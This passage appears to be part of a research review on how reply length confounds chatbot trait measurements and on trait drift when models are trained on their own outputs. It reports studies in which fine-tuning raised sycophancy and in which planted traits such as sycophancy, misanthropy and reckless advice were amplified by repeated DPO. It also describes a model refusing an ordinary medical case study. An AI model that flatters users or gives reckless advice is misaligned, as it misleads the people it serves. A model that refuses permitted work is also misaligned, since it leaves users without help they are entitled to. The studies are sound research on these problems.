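Depth and procedural fidelity shrank a lot but stayed positive, and all four gains were statistically significant in the regression. (The paper's text attaches the figures 0.357 and 0.205 to the matched pairs, but its table gives them as regression estimates.)

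The gain in depth fell from 0.965 to 0.459 after length matching, but this doesn't show that length accounts for 52% of the gain, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Matching drops every pair in which the role made the reply much longer, and those are probably the pairs in which the role changed the model's approach the most. In one case, a model refused to write a medical case study without a role but wrote a detailed one as a "Medical Researcher", and its scores for depth and procedural fidelity both rose from 1.0 to 5.0. The matched average excludes this pair because the refusal was so much shorter than the case study, even though the scores rose because the model agreed to do the task, not because it wrote more words.

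Controlling for length can hide a real difference completely. Suppose a role adds 300 words and 1.5 points of depth to half of the replies and doesn't change the other half, and that length itself has no effect on the score. The average gain is 0.75 points. Matching replies by length keeps only the pairs that the role didn't affect, so the measured gain falls to zero and length seems to explain all of it. A regression that controls for length gives the same wrong result, because the gains appear only where the replies got longer.

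In pairs of replies matched to about the same length, the Qwen models still gave deeper and more usable answers with a role than without one. The paper doesn't report how many pairs were left after matching, so it's hard to know how typical they are.

The regression cut all four gains by similar proportions (63–70%), while matching cut them by 1% to 67%. The regression's similar cuts could mean that the strength of the role's influence drove both the length and all the scores, or that the judge tended to pass more items in longer replies, but the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

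A difference can survive length control and still reflect one judge's preferences. Consistency across turns looks the most robust to length in the matched pairs, but whether a role improves it depends on the judge. When four judges rescored the same 200 pairs without length control, two found that a role improved consistency by about 0.1 points, and two found that it reduced consistency by 0.40 and 0.45. The judges also disagreed on whether a role improved or reduced domain correctness. All four found gains in depth (0.05 to 0.37) and procedural fidelity (0.49 to 0.63).

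The adjusted scores cover only the Qwen family, although the abstract gives the impression that the gains survive length control in all eight models. The researchers chose the Qwen family as the hardest test because its replies grew the most. Some of the other models had little gain to adjust. Llama 3.3 70B gained 0.05 points of depth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth and lost 0.24 points of procedural fidelity.

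### Unsupported claims

The slight drop in non-fabrication disappeared in both analyses. The researchers treat length as a mediator here because the role made the replies longer. Longer, more specific answers give a model more chances to invent a statistic or a medical centre. The researchers sorted 321 such failures from the largest Qwen model by hand and found that a third were unsupported statistics and a quarter were names of people, places or institutions.

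Users still get these extra claims, even though a role doesn't seem to make the Qwen models more likely to invent things in a reply of a given length.

The effect was small to begin with, though. It ranged from −0.12 to zero in the four Qwen models, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better with a role (+0.05). The judge's scores also agreed only moderately with those of three human raters on this measure. Direct comparisons of the two replies give the clearest sign of a problem. In each of the six models compared this way, the judge preferred the reply with a role on non-fabrication only 22–36% of the time, but these comparisons were not adjusted for length.

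### Following exact instructions

Each request also contained one to three instructions that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. The models followed all of these instructions in 75–89% of cases without a role and 52–60% with one, a drop of at least 17 percentage points for every model.

Models were less likely to follow an instruction when given a role, and adjusting for the length of the first reply barely changed this difference. The odds of following an instruction are the probability of following it divided by the probability of not following it. The odds ratio, which is the odds with a role divided by the odds without one, was 0.124 before the adjustment and 0.127 after it. With either ratio, a model that would follow an instruction 90% of the time without a role would follow it about 53% of the time with one.

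There are good reasons to trust this result. A program did the scoring, so a judge's bias toward long answers can't have affected it. The rate also fell in the Claude, Gemini and GPT models, whose replies grew much less than Qwen's.

Extra text causes some of the failures. A user asked for a search pattern that would find mentions of a salary payment in German, with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an explanation that contained four commas. Some instructions also set the number of words or sentences, so writing too much is itself a failure. But across about 33,000 checks, reply length did very little to predict failure in a regression that controlled for role.

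The researchers didn't present following instructions exactly as a measure of conscientiousness, although a careful person might do it. It's a narrow behaviour that can be checked objectively, which is probably why it was so easy to separate from response length.

### Training on people's preferences

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the developer's own problem because it studies what further training does to a model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the choices that 1,500 people had made between chatbot replies. One version learned from everyone's choices pooled together, and another also learned what each individual preferred. Two years after making those choices, 530 of the people came back and chatted with both versions, the original model, and a model whose prompt contained information about them, without knowing which was which.

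The models that wrote the original replies had instructions to stay under 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't sway people's choices. The fine-tuned models still learned to write more, averaging 355 characters in their first replies, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the model with personal information in its prompt.

A judge then rated the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two models for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend instead of a tool. They also gave more specific answers (+0.46) and were slightly less willing to take a clear position (−0.11).

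These trait differences are not adjusted for length. The main analysis controls for conversation topic and differences between participants, but length appears only in separate regressions that predict which models people preferred. The abstract introduces the increases in sycophancy and relationship-seeking with the words "Beyond length biases", so a reader could easily assume that they are adjusted for length.

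Length could matter, since Kirk and colleagues found that sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity all rise with it. The fine-tuned models' first replies were 71 characters longer than the average for the other two models. For length to explain the whole increase in sycophancy, every extra 100 characters would have to add about 0.7 points. That seems like a large effect for ordinary text, but 71 characters is about the length of one flattering sentence. If the extra text is mostly flattery, the fine-tuned models really are more sycophantic, and controlling for length would hide that difference.

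Adjusting for length shrank the preference results. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds that a person would choose it by 1.57. After adjustment, the individually tuned model's advantage over the original was smaller but still significant. The advantage of the model trained on pooled choices shrank much more. People had chosen the model with personal information in its prompt less often, but that difference was no longer significant after adjustment.

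Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that learning individual preferences has benefits beyond longer text, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The two fine-tuned models wrote first replies of about the same length, so comparing them directly already controls for most of the length difference. People rated the individually tuned model only 1.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Studies where length is the finding

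In some studies, a change in length is itself a result, so adjusting for length would remove it. For example, in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, the engineer persona Ron, which had a cue to be brief, produced shorter output.

Findeis and colleagues tracked verbosity alongside other traits in ten models from three companies. Each model answered 500 prompts, and a Gemini judge compared every reply with GPT-4o's. A verbosity score of 0.23 means that the judge picked the model as the wordier one 23 percentage points more often than it picked GPT-4o. The scores for the GPT and Gemini models were:

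| Model | More verbose | Friendlier | More polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | +0.14 | −0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.74 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.59 | +0.04 | −0.07 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, replies became much shorter, less friendly and less polite at the same time, which looks just like the developer's problem. Findeis and colleagues don't adjust friendliness or politeness for length, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the drop would remain at equal length.

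The judge rated GPT-5.3 much less wordy than GPT-4o but still friendlier, and a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave it an even higher score for friendliness (+0.44). If judges just found longer replies friendlier, GPT-5.3 should have scored lower than GPT-4o. Its higher score is decent evidence that something besides length has changed, even without matching replies by length. However, the verbosity score is a judge's opinion rather than a word count, so GPT-5.3's replies could seem less wordy without being much shorter.

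Across all ten models, the published verbosity and friendliness scores correlate at 0.54 when Gemini is the judge and 0.36 when Claude is the judge. These correlations are consistent with a moderate link, but ten models are too few to establish one.

The choice of judge can matter more than length. The two judges' verbosity scores never differed by more than 0.10, but the Gemini judge scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's politeness at +0.47 and the Claude judge scored it at −0.22. Matching the replies by length wouldn't show which politeness score to trust.

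Sometimes matching wouldn't be possible. Findeis and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, the public one and one that Meta had entered on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot replies. The Arena version scored 0.97 for verbosity and 0.95 for enthusiasm against the public one. It was wordier in nearly every pair, so few pairs of equal length would be left for comparing enthusiasm.

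Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied how a long coding session affects a model's replies. They copied the conversation at several points in a real session and added an unrelated question to each copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge rated from 0 to 3 how closely each answer matched the way an assistant usually responds, for example by explaining that it has no personal preferences. After the real session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler.

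To measure length, Ding and colleagues asked for a single computer command with no introduction or formatting. Replies from four Claude models were typically 1.5 to 10 times as long after a real session as after filler, depending on the model and the session. Some of these replies were long because they broke the format instructions. But among pairs in which both replies followed the instructions, the replies after a real session were still 4.5 to 7.3 times as long.

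The effect also depended on the request. Sonnet 4.6's replies were no longer than usual when it was asked for exactly one word or a fixed piece of data, and slightly shorter when it was asked for one sentence. So the coding session didn't make the model wordier in general, and a length difference found with one kind of prompt may not appear with another.

The filler controls for prompt length but not reply length, and the persona scores don't adjust for reply length either. Ding and colleagues confirmed the shift without a judge, using six text features, but one of these is reply length and another is the number of paragraph breaks, so this check can't rule out length as an explanation. It's also unclear which way length would push the score, because naming a favourite language can take fewer words than explaining why one has no favourite.

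As with politeness, the result depends heavily on the judge. In a larger test with Claude Sonnet 5 and 57 sessions, the average drop ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 points across five judges, so they disagreed about whether the model had drifted. Newer models also vary widely. With the main judge, the drop was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost exactly zero for GPT-6.

### Agreeableness and openness

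No published study appears to report agreeableness or openness scores for chatbot replies of matched length, though both traits are among the most commonly measured.

Contreras comes fairly close with a trait called responsiveness. The study calculates correlations between different measures of this trait across 25 models, holding constant the average number of words per response, the amount of formatting and the use of exclamation marks. This adjusts for length, but it shows whether the measures still agree, not whether one model is more responsive than another at equal length. With 25 models and three controls, a correlation also has to be above about 0.42 to be statistically significant.

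In the debates Xu and colleagues ran, length is unlikely to explain the effect of the agreeableness prompts, but debate wins are not a measure of agreeableness.

The developer therefore has no published figure to compare with the fall in the agreeableness difference from 0.50 to 0.40 points. The reductions of 52–70% for expert depth and procedural fidelity are a poor guide, because they concern different skills and come from a study of assigning a role rather than retraining.

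Findeis and colleagues have released the replies from all ten models and the judge's choices for each pair. A researcher could start to fill this gap by counting the words in those replies, keeping the pairs of similar length, and recalculating the scores for friendliness, politeness and empathy. These traits don't fully measure agreeableness, but they come much closer than procedural fidelity does.

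### Results by outcome

| Outcome at equal length | Difference | Study | Length adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived | Models follow exact instructions less often when they have a role | *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* | Regression on the length of the first reply |
| Shrank | A role increases expert depth and procedural fidelity | Same study, Qwen models only | Matching and regression |
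| Shrank in the regression, but much less in matched pairs | A role improves domain correctness and consistency | Same study, Qwen models only | Matching and regression; the direction depends on the judge |
| Shrank | People prefer fine-tuned models | Kirk and colleagues | Regression |
| Vanished | A role leads to more unsupported claims | *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Qwen models only | Matching and regression; the original effect was tiny |
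| Not tested | Fine-tuning increases sycophancy and relationship-seeking | Kirk and colleagues | None in the main trait regressions |
| Not tested | Friendliness and politeness change between model versions | Findeis and colleagues | None |
| Not tested | Models sound less like assistants after long coding sessions | Ding and colleagues | Prompt length only |
| Not tested | Chatbots differ in agreeableness or openness | No published study found | None |

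## Trait drift in models trained on their own outputs

In self-training, developers train a model partly on replies that an earlier version wrote. They do this because a model can produce a lot of text at little cost. But small changes can build up, since each new model is trained on what the last one wrote. If scores for agreeableness and openness fall a little in every round, the model's character may be drifting. The scores may also be falling because the replies are getting shorter or less coherent, or because any further training would move them.

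### The loop and model collapse

The loop starts with a model trained on human-written text. The model generates new text, researchers train the next model on that text, and the process repeats.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the risks of repeatedly training models on their own outputs widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In what they call model collapse, the models first lose the rare parts of the original data. Eventually their output bears little resemblance to that data and often has much less variety. Errors build up because a finite set of generated texts can miss rare outputs by chance, the model may be too simple to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure is imperfect even when the model is flexible enough.

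"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. Each model wrote a 64-token continuation for every 64 tokens of the articles, and the next model trained on these continuations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Performance fell only slightly when each round of training included a random 10% of the original text.

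The average damage was smaller than the jackrabbit example suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's. They also read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight different definitions of it. Some papers count any loss of performance, while others require a loss that grows without limit, so the same experiment can show collapse under one definition but not another. For trait scores, it's more useful to ask which outputs became rarer and by how much.

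### How rare replies disappear

Suppose 2% of a model's replies are long, and the next model is trained on 100 of them chosen at random from all its replies. The probability that none of the 100 is long is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If that happens and the next model exactly copies the frequencies in its training data, it will never write a long reply, and neither will any later model trained the same way.

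The risk grows with each round. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give a formula for it. If the original data contain m long replies, the probability of having lost them all after k rounds is at most

e^(−m × g_k)

Here g_1 is 1, and each later value is 1 − e^(−g), where g is the value before it. This gives 0.63 for the second round, 0.47 for the third and 0.17 for the tenth. With 2% long replies, the limits are as follows (the first is slightly above the exact 13% because the formula gives an upper limit):

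| Rounds | 100 replies per round | 1,000 replies per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 39% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 54% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 71% | 3% |

The number of rounds before a model stops producing an output is roughly proportional to how often that output appeared in the original data. Suresh and colleagues therefore expect forgetting to be slow when each round uses many samples.

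Average length can also drift by chance, even when nothing in the process favours longer or shorter replies. Suppose that reply lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 words, and that each model copies the average and spread of 100 replies from the previous model. The average then typically moves by 8 words per round (80 / √100), in a random direction. After ten rounds, it will typically be about 25 words from where it started.

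Real language models don't copy frequencies this exactly. A model trained on 100 short replies can still write long ones because it learned to do so earlier. But real training loops also contain errors that shift its outputs in the same direction each round. If a token limit cuts off the longest replies, for example, every round of training data will lack them.

In this simple model, the number of long replies lost by chance varies between runs, but their average share over many runs stays at 2%. If replies get shorter in every run, something more than chance is probably responsible.

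### What passes from one round to the next

Researchers can start each round of training from the original model, so that only the generated text carries over from the previous round. They can also continue training the previous round's model, in which case changes to the model itself carry over too and can accumulate.

Continuing to train the same model also mixes the effect of learning from its own text with the effect of further training. After five rounds, the model has learned from five generations of its own text, but it has also had five times as much further training as after one. A restarted model has had only one round of further training, so changes in its later scores are easier to attribute to the text.

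The choice of training data also matters. Shumailov and colleagues restarted from a pre-trained model each round and, in their harsher test, trained it only on generated text. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model to show that training only on generated data always leads to collapse, which can be avoided by keeping the share of generated data below some maximum. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that adding each round's text to the existing data, instead of replacing that data, avoids collapse.

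Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, argue that developers mostly keep old data, add new web text that includes output from many companies' models, and train on a selection of both. In their theory and experiments, models that train on one another's outputs can learn things their own data lacked, but they can also become more alike. So if two chatbots' agreeableness scores converge over time, shared training data could be the reason.

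### Longer answers after three rounds

Self-training can change reply length considerably in a few rounds. In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models to answer questions about medical research abstracts. They first trained the models on 5,000 human-written answers. In each of the next three rounds, they trained the latest version of each model on its own answers to the same questions. A control group kept training on the human answers.

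| Model | Trained on | Words per answer at the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Its own answers | 42.2 | 60.4 |
| 3 billion parameters | Human answers | 42.6 | 37.9 |

The control makes this result convincing. Additional training on human text made the answers slightly shorter, so additional training alone does not explain the extra 18 words. In the model with 0.5 billion parameters, however, answers grew by 5.8 words with self-training and 4.2 with human text, so most of that growth did not depend on the model training on its own outputs.

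The longer answers were also worse by several measures. In the larger model, the share of diseases and chemicals named in the answers that also appeared in the abstract fell by 24 percentage points, but rose by 9 points in the control. Length may explain some of this drop, because an answer that names more things has more chances to name one the abstract doesn't mention, and the study didn't compare answers of equal length. The study reports no increase in repeated phrases, but this is weak evidence because its settings prevented the models from repeating any sequence of three tokens.

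Bhandari and Lingthep didn't measure personality, but a length change of this size could easily distort a trait score. In the invented regression example, each doubling of length added 0.6 points of openness. At that rate, the self-trained model would gain about 0.3 points and the control would lose 0.1, so the self-trained model would look about 0.4 points more open just because of length.

The study used only two random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run. The main measures moved in the same direction with both, but this doesn't show how much self-training would lengthen another model's answers, or that it always lengthens them.

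### Changes that averages hide

Text can also change a lot while its length stays fixed. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, Liu (2026) trained five older models on their own text for ten rounds, each time continuing from the last version. Each model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens per round. Liu counted how often 17 language features occurred per token, so differences in total length can't explain the results.

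For GPT-2, some common measures of complexity rose while many individual features became rarer:

| Measure | Change after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Depth of the grammatical tree of a sentence | +45% |
| Average word length | +25% |
| Distinct words per 100 words | +10% |
| Connecting words such as "however" | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Passives | −56% |
| Subjunctives | −53% |
| Question marks | −92% |
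| Exclamation marks | −99% |

One late example contains the phrase "how quickly humans can adapt rapidly enough so it can become more dangerous", which uses sophisticated words but hardly makes sense. The top three rows alone would suggest that the writing had become richer.

Some of these averages probably rose for simple reasons. Tree depth can increase merely because a model writes longer sentences, which tend to have deeper trees. The texts reached 98 distinct words per 100, far more than normal English, which often repeats words like "the" and "of". Liu generated the texts with a setting that discourages repeated words, and each model then learned from text shaped by that setting, so the effect could compound.

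The effect of such changes on a trait score would depend on the scorer. A researcher who treats varied vocabulary as a sign of openness would conclude that GPT-2 had become more open, while one who treats questions and exclamation marks as signs of warmth or energy would find it colder and less extraverted. Neither result would be strong evidence that the model's disposition had changed.

Liu proposes that features requiring more nested grammar fade faster. Across all five models, this explains some of the pattern (a correlation of 0.54), but the evidence for any single model is weak. For GPT-2 the correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant, and in three shorter repeat runs it was only 0.09 to 0.18. Individual features also moved in opposite directions in different models. Question marks fell by 92% in GPT-2 but rose by 44% in Pythia-1.4B. The prompts were all openings of declarative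 sentences, which may have helped reduce questions and exclamations.

A control that trained GPT-2 on fresh human text showed no link between grammar and the rate of change. Liu describes the changes in this control as near zero, but the fastest-growing feature rose by 0.046 per round on a logarithmic scale, or about 58% over ten rounds. That is more than hedges grew under self-training. Ordinary fine-tuning can evidently greatly change how often a feature appears, so a before-and-after comparison without a control would be hard to interpret.

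### Performance in larger models

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether collapse happens only in tiny models. They used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model went through three rounds of generating a billion tokens of text and then continuing training on them.

The average score on six benchmarks fell slightly, from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, depending on the prompt, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one. Perplexity on the original training text also rose. By contrast, a single round of training on real text raised the smaller model's average to at least 60.6 and left the larger model's almost unchanged, so the training procedure itself didn't cause the decline.

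The researchers call this drop of one or two points model collapse. It qualifies under the strictest definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues list, which count any loss, but the model is still far from useless.

The quality of the text fell much faster. When GPT-4o compared the smaller model's unprompted text with the original training text, it preferred the model's text 10.8% of the time in the first round and 1.4% in the third. When the model was given 64 tokens of real text to continue, this rate fell more slowly, from 19.1% to 12.9%.

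These results show why stable benchmark scores can't rule out trait drift. The benchmarks use multiple-choice or short-answer questions, so a model could become much terser or less friendly in conversation and still score about the same. Nakamura and colleagues didn't measure traits or reply length.

### Whether planted traits grow

The most direct evidence on traits comes from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The researchers gave each model one of seven traits by training it on a few examples, then repeatedly trained new models on the outputs. The traits were sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), mystical effusiveness ("bliss"), pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA, and misalignment (here, giving reckless advice). GPT-4o-mini judged how strongly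 each reply showed the trait on a scale from 1 to 100.

The study compared three kinds of training:

| Training | What the next model learns | Where each round starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | To imitate the last model's replies to requests for advice | The original model | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning | To imitate the last model's free-form documents | The original model | Traits grew in 12 of 270 trials |
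| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | To favour the last model's replies over the original model's | The last model | "Lucky" and "bliss" grew reliably |

A trait counted as amplified if, in any round from the fourth on, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the first model given the trait.

When traits grew under the two kinds of imitation, small changes usually stopped the growth. For example, the score for the "lucky" trait climbed in two settings with 24 initial examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. More data kept a trait steady, in one case for 20 rounds.

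The researchers then reran cases of amplification with new random seeds. When they kept the same first model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, but 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew in only 1 of 170 runs. This last figure makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because some of the retrained first models never properly acquired the trait.

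DPO is different because it trains on pairs of replies and makes one more likely relative to the other. Here, the preferred reply came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, so each round pushed the model further from the original. "Lucky" grew in every run that used at least 80 pairs per round. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

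Roe and colleagues conclude that traits grow because each round of training continues from the last model, but their results suggest that this isn't enough by itself. Continuing from the last model produced no significant amplification in document training and made little difference to hopelessness in supervised fine-tuning. Amplification seems to require both continued training and a preference that consistently favors the same trait. This is somewhat concerning for chatbots because developers update them on people's choices, and people may keep choosing the more flattering reply.

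### When a higher score means worse text

Several of the amplified models had also stopped writing properly. One "lucky" model reached nearly the maximum score with replies made up mostly of emojis. That score seems a poor reason to call it more superstitious than a model that gives coherent advice about omens. An amplified hopelessness model apologised over and over, and other models repeated the prompt.

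Under DPO, the judge's coherence scores usually stayed fairly high. But the average number of characters per sentence had fallen sharply by the fourth round, and the "bliss" replies had turned into strings of very short reassurances. The study reports sentence length but not reply length, and a reply made of many short sentences can still be long. Readers therefore can't tell whether the higher trait scores came with longer or shorter replies.

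The measurements are also fairly coarse. Each trait had only 12 test prompts, and one judge scored both the trait and the coherence. Because a single high round was enough to count, longer runs had more chances to cross the 15-point line by luck. The threshold would also miss changes that matter to the developer, such as the 0.40-point drop in agreeableness on a seven-point scale, which is only about 7 points on a scale from 1 to 100. "Mostly idempotent" therefore means that large, planted traits rarely get much stronger. It doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot's agreeableness stays within half a point.

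### Four explanations for a changed score

A trait score can change during self-training for at least four reasons, and more than one can apply at once:

| Explanation | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | The model has become less kind | Coherent replies of the same length are less kind, and training on human text doesn't have this effect |
| Length | The model writes less, so a judge finds fewer signs of kindness | The change shrinks when reply length stays the same |
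| Lost coherence | The model repeats itself or writes nonsense, and the judge misreads it | Scores change only once the text starts to break down |
| Fine-tuning as such | Any further training of this kind shifts the score | A model trained on human text shifts by the same amount |

Fine-tuning can change trait scores even when a model isn't trained on its own outputs, so the loop is not necessarily the cause of drift. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued training Llama-3-8B on 11 mixtures of human text, such as legal, medical and literary writing, each with the same number of tokens. The resulting models had different Big Five questionnaire scores. Training a model as an assistant can have an even larger effect. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues estimate that assistants score about 1.5 standard deviations higher than base models on openness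 and half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness.

Both of these studies used questionnaires, so they don't show that the models' replies changed to match.

Length is a mediator here, so if self-training makes replies shorter, any reassurance that users lose is still a real effect of the training.

### A study that could tell them apart

The developer would need to train at least three versions of the model from the same starting point. In every round, the developer trains the first version on its own replies. The second version also trains on its own replies, but it generates several for each prompt, and the developer keeps only the one closest in length to the starting model's reply. The third trains on human-written replies to the same prompts, with the same amount of training.

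A chatbot that has never trained on these human replies could change its style a lot in its first round of training on them, which would make it a poor control. To avoid this, Bhandari and Lingthep first trained every version on the human replies and measured changes from that point.

Suppose that after five rounds the results are:

| Trained on | Change in openness | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
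| Its own replies | −0.60 | −100 words |
| Its own replies, chosen for length | −0.25 | −5 words |
| People's replies | −0.15 | −10 words |

A drop of about 0.15 seems to come with any training of this kind, so self-training accounts for the other 0.45. Of that, 0.35 disappears when length stays nearly the same. The last 0.10 could be a change in disposition or coherence. This arithmetic assumes that the effects add up, which may not be true, so the developer should also compare replies of matched length from the first and third versions.

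Here too, choosing replies by length favours unusual ones, so the developer should check how many replies the model has to write before one is the right length. If it takes dozens, the chosen replies no longer represent the model well.

#### Prompts, settings and rounds

The prompts that produce training data, the sampling settings and the token limit should stay the same in every round, preferably without penalties on repeated words, since each new model would learn from their effects. The developer should score the models on a separate set of prompts that never enters training, and twelve prompts are too few for this.

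Scoring the starting model and the model from every later round, rather than only the first and last models, shows the order in which things change. If agreeableness falls in the second round and the text stays coherent until the fifth, lost coherence can't explain the early drop.

#### Checking coherence

A judge can rate coherence, but it should be a different model from the one that scores the trait. Simple measures, such as the share of emojis or repeated phrases, are also useful. Perplexity can be misleading because repetitive text is easy to predict and can therefore score well. Roe and colleagues solve this by also calculating perplexity on small slices of text, where the model can't use earlier repetitions to predict what comes next.

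Removing incoherent replies would leave a selected group, like the emails that officials chose to answer, so the developer should report scores with and without the incoherent replies. The developer could also scramble replies from the starting model and give them to the judge to see which way broken text moves the score. Kaplan's known shares of harmful advice served a similar purpose by showing what a real change looks like.

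#### Repeating the whole chain

A thousand replies from one chain of models can't show what a second chain would do. An accident in the first round affects every later model, so each complete chain counts as one observation. Suppose that the final openness scores of identical chains have a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval for the difference between two versions then extends this far on either side of the estimate:

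| Chains per version | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.19 |

With two chains, even the 0.45-point effect in the example would be well within the margin of error. Five chains would be enough to detect it, but not the remaining 0.10 points. The developer should repeat each chain from the beginning, because Roe and colleagues got very different results when they retrained the first model.

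Three versions with five chains of five rounds each require 75 rounds of training, or 150 if the developer tests both restarting and continuing. That's feasible with small models; Roe and colleagues evaluated more than 1,000 of them.

### What published studies lack

The main studies each have some of these parts, but none has all of them:

| Study | Trait scores | Human-text control | Control of reply length | Repeated runs | Check on text quality |
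|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | None | GPT-2 only | All texts have 256 tokens | Three shorter runs of GPT-2 | Perplexity on the model's own text |
| Bhandari and Lingthep | None | Yes | None | Two | Similarity to human answers, support from the abstract |
| Nakamura and colleagues | None | One round | None | None reported | Benchmarks, perplexity and a judge |
| Roe and colleagues | Seven planted traits | None | None | Ten for each selected setting | A judge, emoji counts and perplexity |

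No study here combined trait scores with a human-text control, and only one scored traits through repeated self-training. None measured openness or agreeableness in replies of equal length, so a developer who sees those scores fall during self-training has no published estimate of how much of the fall to expect from length.

The quickest improvement would be to extend the work of Roe and colleagues in two ways. Counting the words in each reply would show whether length rose or fell along with the traits. Training a matching set of models on human replies to the same requests for advice would show how much the scores change when models aren't trained on their own outputs. For sycophancy and misanthropy, the two planted traits closest to exaggerated and low agreeableness, these additions would rule out some of the four explanations.
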